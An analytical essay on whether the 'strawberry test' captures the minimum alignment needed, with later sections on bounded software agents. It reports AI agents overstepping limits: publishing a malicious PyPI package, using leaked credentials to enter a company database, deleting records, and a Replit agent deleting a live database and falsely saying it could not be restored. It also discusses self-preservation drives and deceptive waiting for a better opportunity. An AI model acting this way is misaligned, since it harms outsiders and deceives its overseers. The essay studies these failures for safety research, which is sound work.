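- Most of the difficulty of alignment is already in the test.
- Any AI aligned well enough for people to survive would pass it.
- Any AI that passed it would be aligned well enough to perform a pivotal act.

Yudkowsky has plainly asserted only the claim about difficulty. In MIRI's transcript of his conversation with Sam Harris, he says the technical difficulty that will sink AI projects and kill people lies in getting an advanced AI to work as intended at all. Soares finds two central problems in the test, directing a capable AGI at a chosen objective and keeping it corrigible, but he doesn't say what share of alignment they make up. Rob Bensinger comes closest to claiming that passing the test would be enough. In 2022 he described it as similar, in difficulty and kind,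 to what an AGI would have to do to stop people from destroying the world with other AGIs.

The claims have different consequences for the minimum. Let S be the set of AIs that would pass the strawberry test, and M the set that meet Yudkowsky's 2022 minimum, which is to carry out a pivotal task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. Let D(S) and D(M) be the work it takes to build the easiest AI in each set. Then

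D(M) ≥ D(S) if every AI in M would pass the test

D(M) ≤ D(S) if every AI that passes the test is in M

If every acceptable AI would pass the strawberry test, building an acceptable AI is at least as hard as building one that passes. It is no harder if every AI that passes is acceptable. The test measures the minimum if both conditions hold, or if the two jobs happen to take about the same amount of work.

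### How much of alignment is in it

Soares's 2022 essay on the central alignment problem gives a reason to think the choice of target hardly matters. He expects many kinds of training to teach an AI the same lessons about thinking accurately, because those lessons rest on a simple logical structure, much as arithmetic underlies every case of counting apples. But an AI can use these skills to pursue any goal. The goal is a "free parameter", and nothing comparable pushes it toward what the developers want.

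He imagines a team called OpenMind that trains an AI to leave a video game whenever certain characters tell it to, and not to strip-mine the landscape in *Minecraft*. The training works, and the team decides that alignment was easy. Later the AI becomes able to master fields like biotechnology. Its skills carry over to the real world without the good habits it learned in the games.

If Soares is right, OpenMind would face the same large obstacle whether it wanted strawberries or a flourishing civilization. That leaves open how much work would remain after the obstacle was gone, and Bensinger thinks a great deal would. He called strawberry alignment "vastly easier" than getting an AI to carry out coherent extrapolated volition, which he expected to require decades of experience with working AGIs. If the strawberry problem took 20 years and the rest took another 30, solving the strawberry problem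 would be 40 per cent of the work, far below Yudkowsky's 90 or 99 per cent.

Bensinger may have been counting everything a good long-run future requires, and Yudkowsky only the part where failure is most likely to kill everyone. Another participant in these debates listed problems that the makers of a safe strawberry AI might not have solved, such as how to combine many people's preferences or how to apply human values in very strange situations. These problems are serious, but people could work on them after surviving the first powerful AI. Yudkowsky's figure is therefore much more plausible as an estimate of what survival requires than of everything alignment requires.

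### An AI that would not stand idle

In 2022 Alex Turner, who had developed attainable utility preservation, objected that a well-aligned AI might fail the test. About 1.8 people die every second, so if making the strawberries took ten years, about 570 million people would die. To pass, an AI that cared about human life, or about cooperating with people, would have to stand by during these deaths while the danger from unaligned AI grew. By the end it would know how to build living tissue cell by cell, and could probably make replacement organs, but the test would require it to put the strawberries on the plate and do nothing more. Turner added that an AI would seem to have to lack any drive to preserve itself in order to pass.

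Such an AI might still agree to stand idle if people asked it to. It could understand that its operators had no way of confirming its motives, so they couldn't tell whether it was overriding orders for good reasons or bad ones. Soares allowed for something like this when he said an AI could pass by being very well aligned with people's intuitive idea of inaction.

But Turner's argument needs only one acceptable AI that would fail the test, and there surely could be one. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he no longer cares how a solution works, only that there is good reason to believe a pivotally useful AGI won't kill everyone. An AI that ended the danger and then insisted on curing diseases would meet that standard but fail the strawberry test. So passing the test is not necessary for meeting the minimum.

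### Dogs instead of strawberries

This doesn't yet show that the minimum is lower than what the test requires, because a caring AI that fails the test might be even harder to build than an obedient one that passes. Turner's second argument was about which goals a trained mind is likely to acquire.

He thought it would be very hard to raise a person whose main value was duplicating one strawberry, even with a deep understanding of human motivation. He believed people's values grow through reinforcement learning in the brain, in which rewards strengthen the thoughts and actions that led to them, and he expected AIs trained by reinforcement to acquire values in a similar way. The only intelligences anyone has seen don't seem able to acquire a value like the strawberry one.

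But many people do love dogs, so some process is known to produce intelligent minds that care about them. Turner therefore thought an AGI that makes lots of dogs would be far easier to build than one that passes the strawberry test. He thought an AGI that makes lots of diamonds would be only a little harder to build than the dog one, and a diamond maximizer harder still. He suggested that researchers would do better to study how to make an AGI care about dogs, because solving the strawberry problem might be much harder than aligning an AI for a pivotal act.

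Yudkowsky would agree that current methods wouldn't produce a mind devoted to two strawberries. He told Harris that people could build a mind whose only defect is believing that 51 is a prime number, but only if they understood what they were doing far better than they do now. He thinks training's failure to produce such odd minds on request shows how little control developers have, while Turner sees it as a reason to choose a goal that training does produce.

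The example of dogs also fits both views. Yudkowsky counts love of dogs among the many small goals people ended up with instead of a concern for spreading their genes. Turner could answer that evolution supplied the brain's learning system and its rewards, and that people then acquired their particular values during their lives. Parents can't reprogram a child, but a child who grows up with a friendly dog will often like dogs. Developers may likewise have more influence over an AI's values than the comparison with natural selection suggests.

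Turner is probably right that some goals are easier to produce than others, which weakens the idea that the goal is a completely free parameter. But an AI that makes lots of dogs would not meet the 2022 minimum, because it could cover the planet in kennels and leave no room for people. Caring about dogs may not even protect the dogs, since people who love them have bred pugs that struggle to breathe. For the minimum to fall, the easy goals have to include one that keeps people alive when a very capable AI pursues it. People who care about other people are an encouraging example, though none of them has had the abilities of such an AI.

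### Stopping after one

Turner's remaining objection is that an agent may not learn to stop when its job is done. He imagined an agent that learns to escape from mazes. It first acquires a simple habit, such as moving toward a red exit when it sees one. Later it learns to plan. When the exit is close in a straight line, it searches every sequence of four moves, and if that fails, it goes back to the habit. Everything it has learned pushes it toward the exits of mazes, and nothing in its training has taught it that one maze is enough.

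Turner expected the same of an AI that had learned to breed puppies. The thinking that led to the first puppy would restart and lead to a plan for a second. The AI would also notice that it couldn't produce the second puppy if someone switched it off, so it would have a reason to protect itself. He doubted that developers could train a highly sophisticated mind and then have it "stop on a dime" after a single task.

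He agrees with MIRI that stopping is hard, which strengthens his objection to the test. If trained minds naturally keep going, the easiest safe AI to build may be one that keeps going in a direction people like. Such an AI would fail the strawberry test, so the test requires a kind of restraint that may not be necessary for human survival.

So far, language models have not behaved as Turner predicted. When asked to fix a bug, a model usually fixes it, reports back and waits. One critic of Arbital's writing on corrigibility said that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, seemed to meet Arbital's criteria for when a solution would be necessary. The critic asked sarcastically who would predict that the model would hack into Anthropic to prevent its own retirement, and argued that the supposed difficulty had little to do with how such agents behave. If stopping is a fairly ordinary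 thing to teach, the strawberry test is somewhat less difficult and Turner's complaint about it is somewhat weaker. Soares would expect stopping to be one of the habits that fail once an AI's abilities carry over to much more powerful actions.

### Where "nothing else" ends

Another critic found the test confusing because it sets no clear limit on the AI's effects. The AI has to get the atoms for the strawberries from somewhere. Even if it did all its research in simulation, its computers would use energy, and someone would eventually have to make DNA or another physical product. The critic preferred a test named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a simple robot enters a random home and makes coffee with whatever is there. People could easily check whether anything outside the home had changed. The critic said that if alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky thinks, the coffee test should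 be just as hard as the strawberry test.

Bensinger replied that "nothing else" mainly means that the AI does not steer or directly change the large-scale state of the world. People could put plenty of supplies in a room or, if necessary, a football stadium, and have the AI do the job there. Making coffee would not be a substitute task, because a much less intelligent robot could do it. A person could also steer the robot remotely while watching through a camera.

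This deals with the atoms and explains why coffee is too easy a task, but it doesn't cover what happens to the technology afterwards. Bensinger counted indirect effects only if the AI deliberately steered the world toward them. An AI could therefore pass the test even if it left a working tissue printer in the stadium and did nothing about the people who came to collect it. Destroying the printer to protect the world would count as steering.

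One alignment researcher concluded that no formula can separate the side effects that matter from those that don't without drawing on human values. For example, the AI might calculate that moving its materials has very slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably alter the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by mass displaced, killing everyone would be a trivial effect by comparison. But people mind being killed, and they don't mind the change in orbits any more than they mind chaotic changes in the weather. The AI also has to decide who may use its inventions, which again depends on what people value. On this view, developers can't first build a safe strawberry-maker and add human values later.

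Two other researchers thought this exaggerated how much the AI needs. One compared the AI to a well-motivated personal assistant, who explains the options to an employer and asks which to take. The other imagined working for someone called Alice. An assistant could probably follow her instruction to "avoid anything I would consider a catastrophe, and when in doubt do nothing", but if she asked the assistant to turn all her preferences into a formula and maximize it, a small misunderstanding could be disastrous.

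The second researcher also separated learning a concept from making an AI care about it. An AI might learn from YouTube videos what people widely regard as uncontroversial. More complicated norms would require more videos, but getting the AI to respect them would take the same work. Language models support the part about learning, since they already answer correctly that people would mind being killed more than a change in orbits. The hard part is making the AI want to stay within the boundary of "nothing else", which is vague, but no vaguer than many instructions that a sensible employee follows.

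### A hundred thousand years of work

If a thousand people could make the strawberries in about a hundred years, as one person guessed, the job would take about 100,000 person-years. That person didn't think anyone was deeply confused about how to proceed. The team would have to solve a very large number of moderately hard problems, such as growing fruit from ovaries away from the plant, as researchers have done with tomatoes, and making cells that divide only on a signal. Much of what the team learned would apply only to the genome of that particular strawberry. The team would also have to preserve the plate for decades, since one wording of the test specifies "this particular plate here".

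If that is right, passing the test may not require the kind of mind it was meant to require. Many AIs, each no smarter than a good biologist, could work on the problems in parallel, and people could check a lot of the steps. This is close to how Christiano expected early AIs to do large projects.

A commenter on Soares's essay asked why an AI should become determined to pursue goals and avoid shutdown as early as it becomes superhuman at science, even if the two have the same underlying logic. The commenter compared this with someone before the industrial revolution arguing that, because matter and energy are fundamentally the same, machines that produce huge amounts of energy will soon produce huge amounts of matter. The premise is true, but a one-gigawatt power station would have to run for almost three years to release the energy equivalent of one kilogram of matter. Similarly, an AI might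 become skilled at science long before it develops the dangerous kind of determination.

There are three difficulties with taking much comfort from this:

- The plan is only a sketch. Another participant pointed out that tiny differences would grow chaotically, so the berries would need constant correction from inside. The plan's author agreed and expected researchers to discover that parts of it wouldn't work.
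- A pivotal act has a deadline. A hundred thousand AIs could in principle supply the labor in a year, but a strawberry takes about a month to ripen. A hundred experiments, each depending on the last, would take more than eight years.
- A group can be dangerous even if its members aren't. As one of Soares's critics observed, no individual human ever outcompeted the other animals. Humanity did so collectively, and a large collection of AIs might do the same to humanity.

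The finished technology would be dangerous whoever developed it. The participant who doubted the plan thought people who could copy strawberries this precisely might not find it much harder to mass-produce identical humans. The argument about many small problems is therefore good evidence that the job doesn't require a single brilliant mind, but weaker evidence that a group of AIs could do it safely.

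### Learning what the user wants

Vanessa Kosoy, who has her own mathematical research program in alignment, thought MIRI had picked the harder approach. She considered AIs that learn a model of the world and a goal, then use both to make plans. The plans should carry over well to new situations, because the AI can test them in its model. The goal is harder to get right, because what people want is complicated and the evidence about it may contain systematic errors.

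MIRI's answer was to give the AI a narrow task, which is simpler to specify, and to add corrigibility. Kosoy objected that corrigibility isn't a very natural property and that people hardly know what they mean by it even informally. She would have the AI learn its user's preferences directly, which she believes is easier. Her proposal goes roughly as follows:

- Find a mathematical way of working out what goal a system is pursuing from how it behaves. It should apply to a person but find no goal in a rock.
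- Define which programs are running in the universe, and treat the user as one of them.
- Have the AI identify the right program through a kind of "handshake" with the user.
- Let it infer preferences only from what the user did in the past.

The last step addresses a weakness of User2's button. An AI that tries to satisfy User2's future judgments can gain by fooling her or changing what she wants, but it can't change what she has already done. However, a person's past behavior also contains mistakes, and it provides little evidence of their preferences about technologies they have never seen.

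Kosoy acknowledged a serious remaining gap. The AI might come to believe that it lives in a simulation run by a powerful and very unhuman creator, and act to please that creator. She proposed a filter to make the AI reject such beliefs but had not shown that the filter would fully solve the problem.

If her approach worked, the easiest safe AI to build might never pass the strawberry test, because it would keep doing what its user wanted after the strawberries were finished. The test would then overstate the minimum alignment needed. Nobody has built such an AI, so for now her approach is a reason to doubt that the strawberry task is the easiest target, but it is little evidence that aligning an AI with its user's preferences is easier.

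### From the plate to a pivotal act

The test could also understate the minimum, if an AI can pass it and still be unfit for a pivotal act. In Bensinger's stadium, for example, the AI works with supplies people have given it, in a place they control, on something nobody is trying to prevent. Burning all GPUs would involve the whole world and many determined opponents.

| | Two identical strawberries | Many dogs | Burning all GPUs |
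|---|---|---|---|
| Must the AI stop? | Yes | No | Yes, unless it has to keep destroying new chips |
| Where does it work? | Possibly in one stadium | Anywhere it can keep dogs | All over the world |
| Do people try to stop it? | Probably not | Only if it takes too much | Yes |
| Do any minds already have this goal? | None known | Yes, some people | Perhaps, but nobody able to achieve it |
| Would the AI meet the 2022 minimum? | Not by doing this job alone | No | Yes, if the risk of mass death is low enough |

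Bensinger thought the pivotal acts he found most promising were much more like the strawberry task, but outsiders can't check this without knowing which acts he meant.

Even Bensinger didn't think strawberry alignment was enough. He expected it to be brittle and to depend on people choosing exactly the right tasks and procedures. Someone would still have to build the AGI and use it. He thought humanity would have double-digit odds (at least 10 per cent) of surviving and flourishing if people knew how to align an AI this far.

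*Types and Degrees of Alignment* gives some reasons the remaining risk could be so large. Mowshowitz wants an AGI to do something a person selected, but he also wants its alignment to suit its role, to result in people choosing to stay in control, and to last through fast and unpredictable change. Passing the strawberry test would provide little information about whether people will stay in control.

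A single success would also be poor evidence that the AI was safe. Suppose its makers think it equally likely that the AI has a 1 per cent or a 49 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe on each job. If it makes the strawberries without a catastrophe, the probability that its risk is 1 per cent rises to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.51), or 66 per cent. An AI that was behaving well while it waited for a better opportunity would pass every time. One commenter on Mowshowitz's list regarded the strawberries as a thought experiment rather than an actual evaluation, meant to show that people should judge and align an AI's reasoning, plans and behavior as well as its goals.

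### A strict test and a loose minimum

Taken literally, "nothing else" and "if there are any survivors" set different thresholds. An AI that ended the danger from AGI but caused a global recession would fail the first and easily meet the second. An AI that behaved perfectly in its stadium but could not be trusted outside it would meet the first but fail the second.

People sometimes attach the 50 per cent limit to the strawberry task. The AI then no longer has to avoid every disruption, and the main difference from the 2022 minimum is the task. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* avoids both this minimal standard and the opposite extreme, under which people would have to be happy to give an AI arbitrary power. Much of the disagreement about how hard alignment is may come from people choosing different standards between these two.

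The strict and loose thresholds could still take almost the same work to reach. If Yudkowsky is right that nearly all the effort goes into making mass death less than certain, an AI that leaves survivors is already close to one that leaves everything else alone. If risk instead falls gradually with effort, there may be many AIs that cause damage, even serious damage, without killing a billion people. Builders would reach those well before one that passed the strawberry test.

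*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* supports the gradual view by comparing AIs with image classifiers. Classifiers sort pictures in partly inhuman ways, and they can mislabel specially altered images that wouldn't fool a person. But they are reliable enough for practical use, even on pictures unlike those in their training. AIs with strange motives might similarly behave well enough in the situations they actually meet. The essay still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives to make a smarter-than-human AI turn down power.

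Part of the danger is that an AI that searches for plans may find exactly the ones where its motives differ from its users' wishes, whereas an image classifier doesn't search for the pictures that fool it.

Today's AI systems often cause minor damage and have never come close to killing a billion people, as one would expect if failures varied widely in severity. But none of these systems has done anything as powerful as a pivotal act, and Yudkowsky predicted that many of the worst problems would appear only in AIs capable of one. If there is a sudden jump from minor failures to catastrophic ones, it would be at a level of ability that nobody has yet been able to test safely.

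## Software agents given bounded jobs: what they do beyond the job

Companies now sell software agents that slightly resemble a Task AGI. A software agent is a language model that can use tools such as a web browser or a command line. A person gives it a task, and it works for anywhere from a minute to more than a day, reports back and stops. These agents can't perform a pivotal act, but they do real jobs and leave detailed records of their actions. MIRI had no comparable records when it wrote about cauldrons and strawberries.

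### How an agent starts and stops

An ordinary program runs the agent in a loop. It gives the model the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. The model writes a reply that may contain a command, such as one to open a file or run a test. The program carries out the command, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The job ends when the model replies without a command, the job reaches a limit on time or spending, or a person interrupts it.

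An agent therefore doesn't have to be a mild optimizer to stop. After it sends its last message, the model doesn't run again until somebody writes to it, so it can't go back and check the cauldron for leaks. The broom had no outer program to end its run, so it would stop only if more work couldn't raise its score.

Ending the loop doesn't recall an email the agent has sent or switch off a server it has started, just as shutting down the AI that paints cars might leave its nanomachines running. The program also keeps prompting the model for the next step until the model writes a final reply or reaches a limit, even if the job is going badly.

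### From one hour's work to 27

METR measures a job's size by how long a skilled person would need to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of job it completes half the time. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

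If the guess is right that a thousand people could make the two strawberries in a hundred years, the job would take about 200 million hours of work. That is 7.4 million times 27 hours, or about 23 more doublings, which would take just under seven years at the current rate. This is a weak forecast, since METR's tasks are mostly software and a strawberry experiment has to wait for the fruit to grow. But today's jobs are far smaller than the ones MIRI had in mind, and the gap could close quickly.

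Agents do less well where success is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This weakness matters for a bounded job because an agent needs judgment to follow the instruction "do nothing else". Developers can automatically reward an agent for passing a test, but they can't automatically check everything it should have left alone.

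Many agents working together can already do much larger jobs than one agent can. In the spring of 2026, Bun, a set of tools for running and testing JavaScript programs, consisted of 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner had Anthropic's model Claude translate it into another language, Rust, in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in 2025. He estimated that a small team would have needed a full year. For a team of four, that is about 8,000 hours of work, or 300 times METR's longest time horizon.

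The job was unusually easy to specify. The new program had to behave like the old one, and Bun already had tests, with about a million checks, that worked on either version. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, had it write the conclusions into a guide, and tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth made corrections. The reviewers caught some serious memory errors in plausible-looking code that the Rust compiler had accepted.

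The agents shared a folder, and about two minutes into the full run, one of them ran a command that sets aside all unfinished changes in it, including the other agents' changes. Another agent restored changes that had been set aside, and then an agent ran a command that discards unfinished changes altogether. Each command makes sense for a programmer working alone. Sumner had Claude ban such commands in the agents' instructions and split the agents across four folders, with sixteen agents in each.

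Banning particular commands, like adding penalties to Mickey's list, doesn't prevent side effects that nobody has thought of. It was enough here because Sumner was watching, the damage was obvious, and the agents had lost only a few minutes' work.

Sumner reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had used the Rust version since 17 June and that "barely anyone noticed". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found evidence of the new version in his own copy of Claude Code. Replacing half a million lines of code with few users noticing is close to what "nothing else" would mean for a job of this size. The result was partly due to Sumner, who spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and changing the process whenever it went wrong.

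### An exercise that reached the real internet

Bun's agents could finish their job with the means they had been given. Several Claude models did much more damage in exercises where they probably could not.

In a "capture the flag" exercise, a model has to retrieve a secret piece of data, the flag, from a target machine. Anthropic uses these exercises to measure its models' hacking ability before release, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. An outside partner built a group of these exercises and mistakenly left them connected to the internet. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but not which systems belonged to the exercise.

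In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, and it tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency to pay for one before it found a free service. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a real security company's database.

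Every step served the exercise. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of this incident and three related ones, and found no sign that the models had goals beyond the jobs they had been given. It blamed recklessness, which it defined as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on.

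An agent can go after money, accounts and access without any lasting desire for them, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale. The comparison with the broom helps explain why this job went so much further than most. The broom was already almost certain of success when it began to overdo the job, whereas an agent that has not found its flag still has almost everything to gain from another attempt. A bounded job limits an agent's effort only once the agent has finished, and if no permitted method works, it may never finish. Anthropic admitted that it had never tested an exercise that both lacked an intended solution within the exercise's limits and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

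Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first thought the model was simply mistaken, which would make the incident mostly a failure of the set-up. Its researchers then restarted the model from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but its behavior hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies shown individual results without the preceding record were also much more likely to recognise a real system. Having a job to finish seems to have distorted how the model read the evidence.

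Two other models went wrong in different ways:

| Model | What it concluded | What it did | What held it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It was in a simulation | Published a malicious package and entered a company's database | Only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real |
| Internal research model | It was in a copy of the entire internet | Broke into outsiders' accounts | Realising its mistake, although it usually carried on when researchers reran the episode |
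| Claude Opus 4.7 | Its target was a real company, but part of the exercise | Copied user data in bulk and deleted records | Added clues that nobody had authorised the attack |

In the remaining incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but the exercise gave it no way to stop, and it then broke into outside systems. The case differs from MIRI's examples, which are about machines that have no reason to stop.

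Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other cases as serious. That makes the incidents sound rarer than they are, because in most of those records the model probably had no chance to harm an outsider. Fewer than 2 per cent of the records showed enough sign of internet access to get a second check.

Ordinary users have had trouble with reckless agents too. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit, and had told it to make no more changes without his permission. The agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It also told him that he couldn't restore the data, though he could. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, which protects live data but doesn't make the agent more careful.

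### How often agents overstep

The rate of harmful actions depends heavily on how tempting the test is. In one of the more tempting tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a capture-the-flag exercise 43 times with Mythos 5 and deliberately left the internet available. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine runs (21 per cent) the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. With so few runs, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 11 to 35 per cent.

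To compare models, Anthropic built a simulated version of the PyPI incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of attempts, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30 per cent. The newer models did harm only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation. The lower rate is encouraging, but nobody can be sure what those models would do on the real internet.

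Tests of ordinary coding work gave lower but still substantial rates. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, that earlier model behaved destructively in 18 to 25 per cent of cases, compared with 40 to 48 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. In these tests, researchers had written the start of the model's response, which can start a model on a bad action that it then has to correct. When Anthropic monitored Mythos Preview more broadly, fewer than 0.01 per cent of its replies involved getting around a restriction.

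| Setting | Model | Rate of harmful or forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated version of the PyPI incident | Mythos 5 | About 80% of attempts |
| The same | Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | About 30% of attempts |
| Coding, with the start of the response supplied | Opus 4.6 | 40–48% |
| The same | Mythos Preview | 18–25% |
| AISI's exercise, with internet access | Mythos 5 | 21% of runs |
| General monitoring | Mythos Preview | Under 0.01% of replies |

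Even the last figure could matter in a long job. If each reply had an independent 0.01 per cent chance of breaking a restriction, a job with 1,000 replies would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one violation.

Most of the known cases are minor. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds, all with minimal effects on the outside world. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on the pages it could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In several of these cases, the agent treated an obstacle as a problem to solve, when a sensible employee would have asked someone.

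Nearly all these figures are about Anthropic's models, but that may be because Anthropic publishes so much about them. Other developers also disclosed cybersecurity incidents in 2026, including one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

### The rules developers now write

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution set out how the two companies want their models to behave. Both now contain much of what Yudkowsky asked of the car-painting AI in 2016. The comparison below uses the Model Spec as of late 2025 and the constitution published in January 2026.

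| Yudkowsky's requirement | Model Spec | Constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Do the job and nothing further | Pursue only goals that follow from the instructions | Stay within what people have asked for and authorised |
| Don't hurt bystanders | Limit side effects that users or other affected people wouldn't endorse, especially irreversible ones | Take special care before any destructive action |
| Stop when told to, along with everything the AI has built | Stop at an agreed time, and end any other agents or processes it has started | Don't undermine people's ability to correct the model or shut it down |
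| Take no more resources than the job needs, and ask before using new ones | Agree in advance on what the model may spend or acquire | Don't gain power in unauthorised ways |

OpenAI's time limit is better than the broom's 1 pm deadline because it applies to the agent instead of the cauldron. The agent has to stop at the agreed time, even if more work would help, unless somebody approves an extension. But the limit doesn't prevent damage before then. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a one-day limit would have cut short only the longest.

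The main difference from MIRI's approach is that both companies wrote these rules in ordinary language and rely on the model to know what people would endorse, much as Christiano had recommended.

Neither document calls for an abortable plan in Yudkowsky's sense. The Model Spec does favor reversible steps, which is probably enough for editing code. It would help much less with a newly published software package, because taking the package down doesn't remove it from the fifteen systems that have already installed it.

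A model can also know a rule and break it, which is a more serious problem. Anthropic's constitution warns agents that meet an obstacle to be especially careful about concluding that a situation is unreal or that a safeguard doesn't apply. Mythos 5 later reached almost exactly that kind of conclusion. In a business test, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. These cases support Yudkowsky's distinction between what an AI can predict about people's wishes and what it prefers to do, but they also show that its preferences can be fairly ordinary, such as a preference for finishing the job.

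### Do these jobs count?

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. Yudkowsky once proposed coherent extrapolated volition as the goal for a sovereign, and MIRI considered it far too difficult for a first AGI. It can start from one mind instead of all humanity. Hubinger thought it would be a close call whether to trust the extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, or that of a typical person, and said he would probably pick Claude.

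There is a good case that capable systems already do bounded jobs and stop. The Bun agents made a very large change, kept to it and left users with a working program. Barnett predicted that near-future AIs would not fail dramatically at filling a cauldron, and his prediction has held up for jobs like this. Even the reckless models kept to their exercises, and none showed signs of building up power for later use. Ordinary training has produced a useful amount of restraint without the mathematical account of it that researchers at MIRI once looked for.

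Yudkowsky would reply that none of these jobs is dangerous enough to be a relevant test, because restraint would have to carry over from safe training to dangerous work. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he argued that becoming much more intelligent is a drastic change, because the AI gains new options and probably new ways of thinking. A problem that developers suppressed with one fix may then return. Sumner can add a line to the agents' instructions when they discard one another's work, but only because he is still there to notice.

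Soares expected an AI's abilities to abruptly outgrow its good habits, which he called a "sharp left turn". This could happen without the AI rewriting itself, since humans overtook the other animals without being able to rewire their own brains.

He also said in advance that better answers to moral questions would not reassure him. Chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do. That doesn't mean chimpanzees would be more willing to give up their hunger and eat only for the sake of their genes if both species became intelligent enough to understand evolution. Similarly, an agent that learns to stop after a job more readily than its predecessors did may be no more likely to stop once it has much better options.

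This argument is coherent, but almost nothing that present systems do could count against it. Soares conceded that people who doubted him would probably keep doubting until it was too late, and called this property of his view inconvenient. If good behavior by weak systems is poor evidence for optimism, their misbehavior should also be weak evidence for pessimism, unless it shows a mechanism that would grow stronger as systems become more capable.

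The incidents don't show a simple link of that kind. Mythos 5 behaved worst, but the internal research model, which was about as capable, stopped once it realised the internet was real, at least on that occasion. Later models were less reckless. At today's capability levels, a model's restraint seems to depend a good deal on how its developer trains it, as well as on how capable it is.

Anthropic's testing is better evidence for Yudkowsky's view than the models' behavior is. The company audited Mythos 5 before release, and nothing in the audits indicated misbehavior this severe. Yudkowsky had accepted that developers might deliberately produce a future problem early, in a safer system, to practise on it. He thought this would work only if they foresaw every problem that mattered, produced each one, and found solutions that still held in the more dangerous system. Anthropic added a misconfigured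 exercise with no permitted solution to its tests only after real companies had been harmed.

### Evidence that restraint carries over

Researchers have begun to measure how well alignment training carries over to situations unlike those in the training data, though the differences they test are much smaller than the one Yudkowsky was worried about. In May 2026 Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic published *Teaching Claude Why*, a set of experiments on older Claude models. After they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its rate of misbehavior fell to about zero on a test that placed the model itself in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, or on stories about AIs that behaved well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the model's test score but didn't improve its behavior in separate audits.

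The direct training resembles what Soares's imaginary OpenMind team did, and it failed to carry over, as he would have predicted. Training on advice and reasons carried over much better. Soares said that nothing pulls an AI's goals toward what its developers want, but these results suggest that some kinds of training can provide at least a modest pull. However, the experiments changed only the model's circumstances, not its level of ability.

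*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is less encouraging. Jack Lindsey, who is on the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside neural networks, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, since some methods can work well even if the usual result is disappointing. But the assessment is striking because Anthropic has more experience with such training than almost anyone. If good character often fails to carry over from one context to another at the same level of ability, there is less reason to trust it across a large increase in ability.

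The nearest thing to a test on stronger systems is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026). For each of ten known faults, such as deception or flattery, they gave AI agents the bounded research job of finding training methods that would reduce the fault in a model while leaving its abilities mostly intact. The agents' best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods did better than those from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

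This supports Christiano's hope that early AIs would help with alignment research. It is weaker evidence about carry-over, because it shows that the training method worked on larger models, whereas Yudkowsky was asking whether a disposition instilled in a weaker system would survive as that system became more powerful. The researchers also chose faults that existing benchmarks could measure, whereas Anthropic's audits missed the recklessness of Mythos 5 partly because no benchmark covered it.

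Anthropic has a similar result for biased reasoning. When it added more alignment exercises to a model's training, the model showed less biased reasoning on a test that the training hadn't included. The extra exercises seem to help, but Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the fault in Mythos 5, so it does not have a full explanation.

### What could change people's minds

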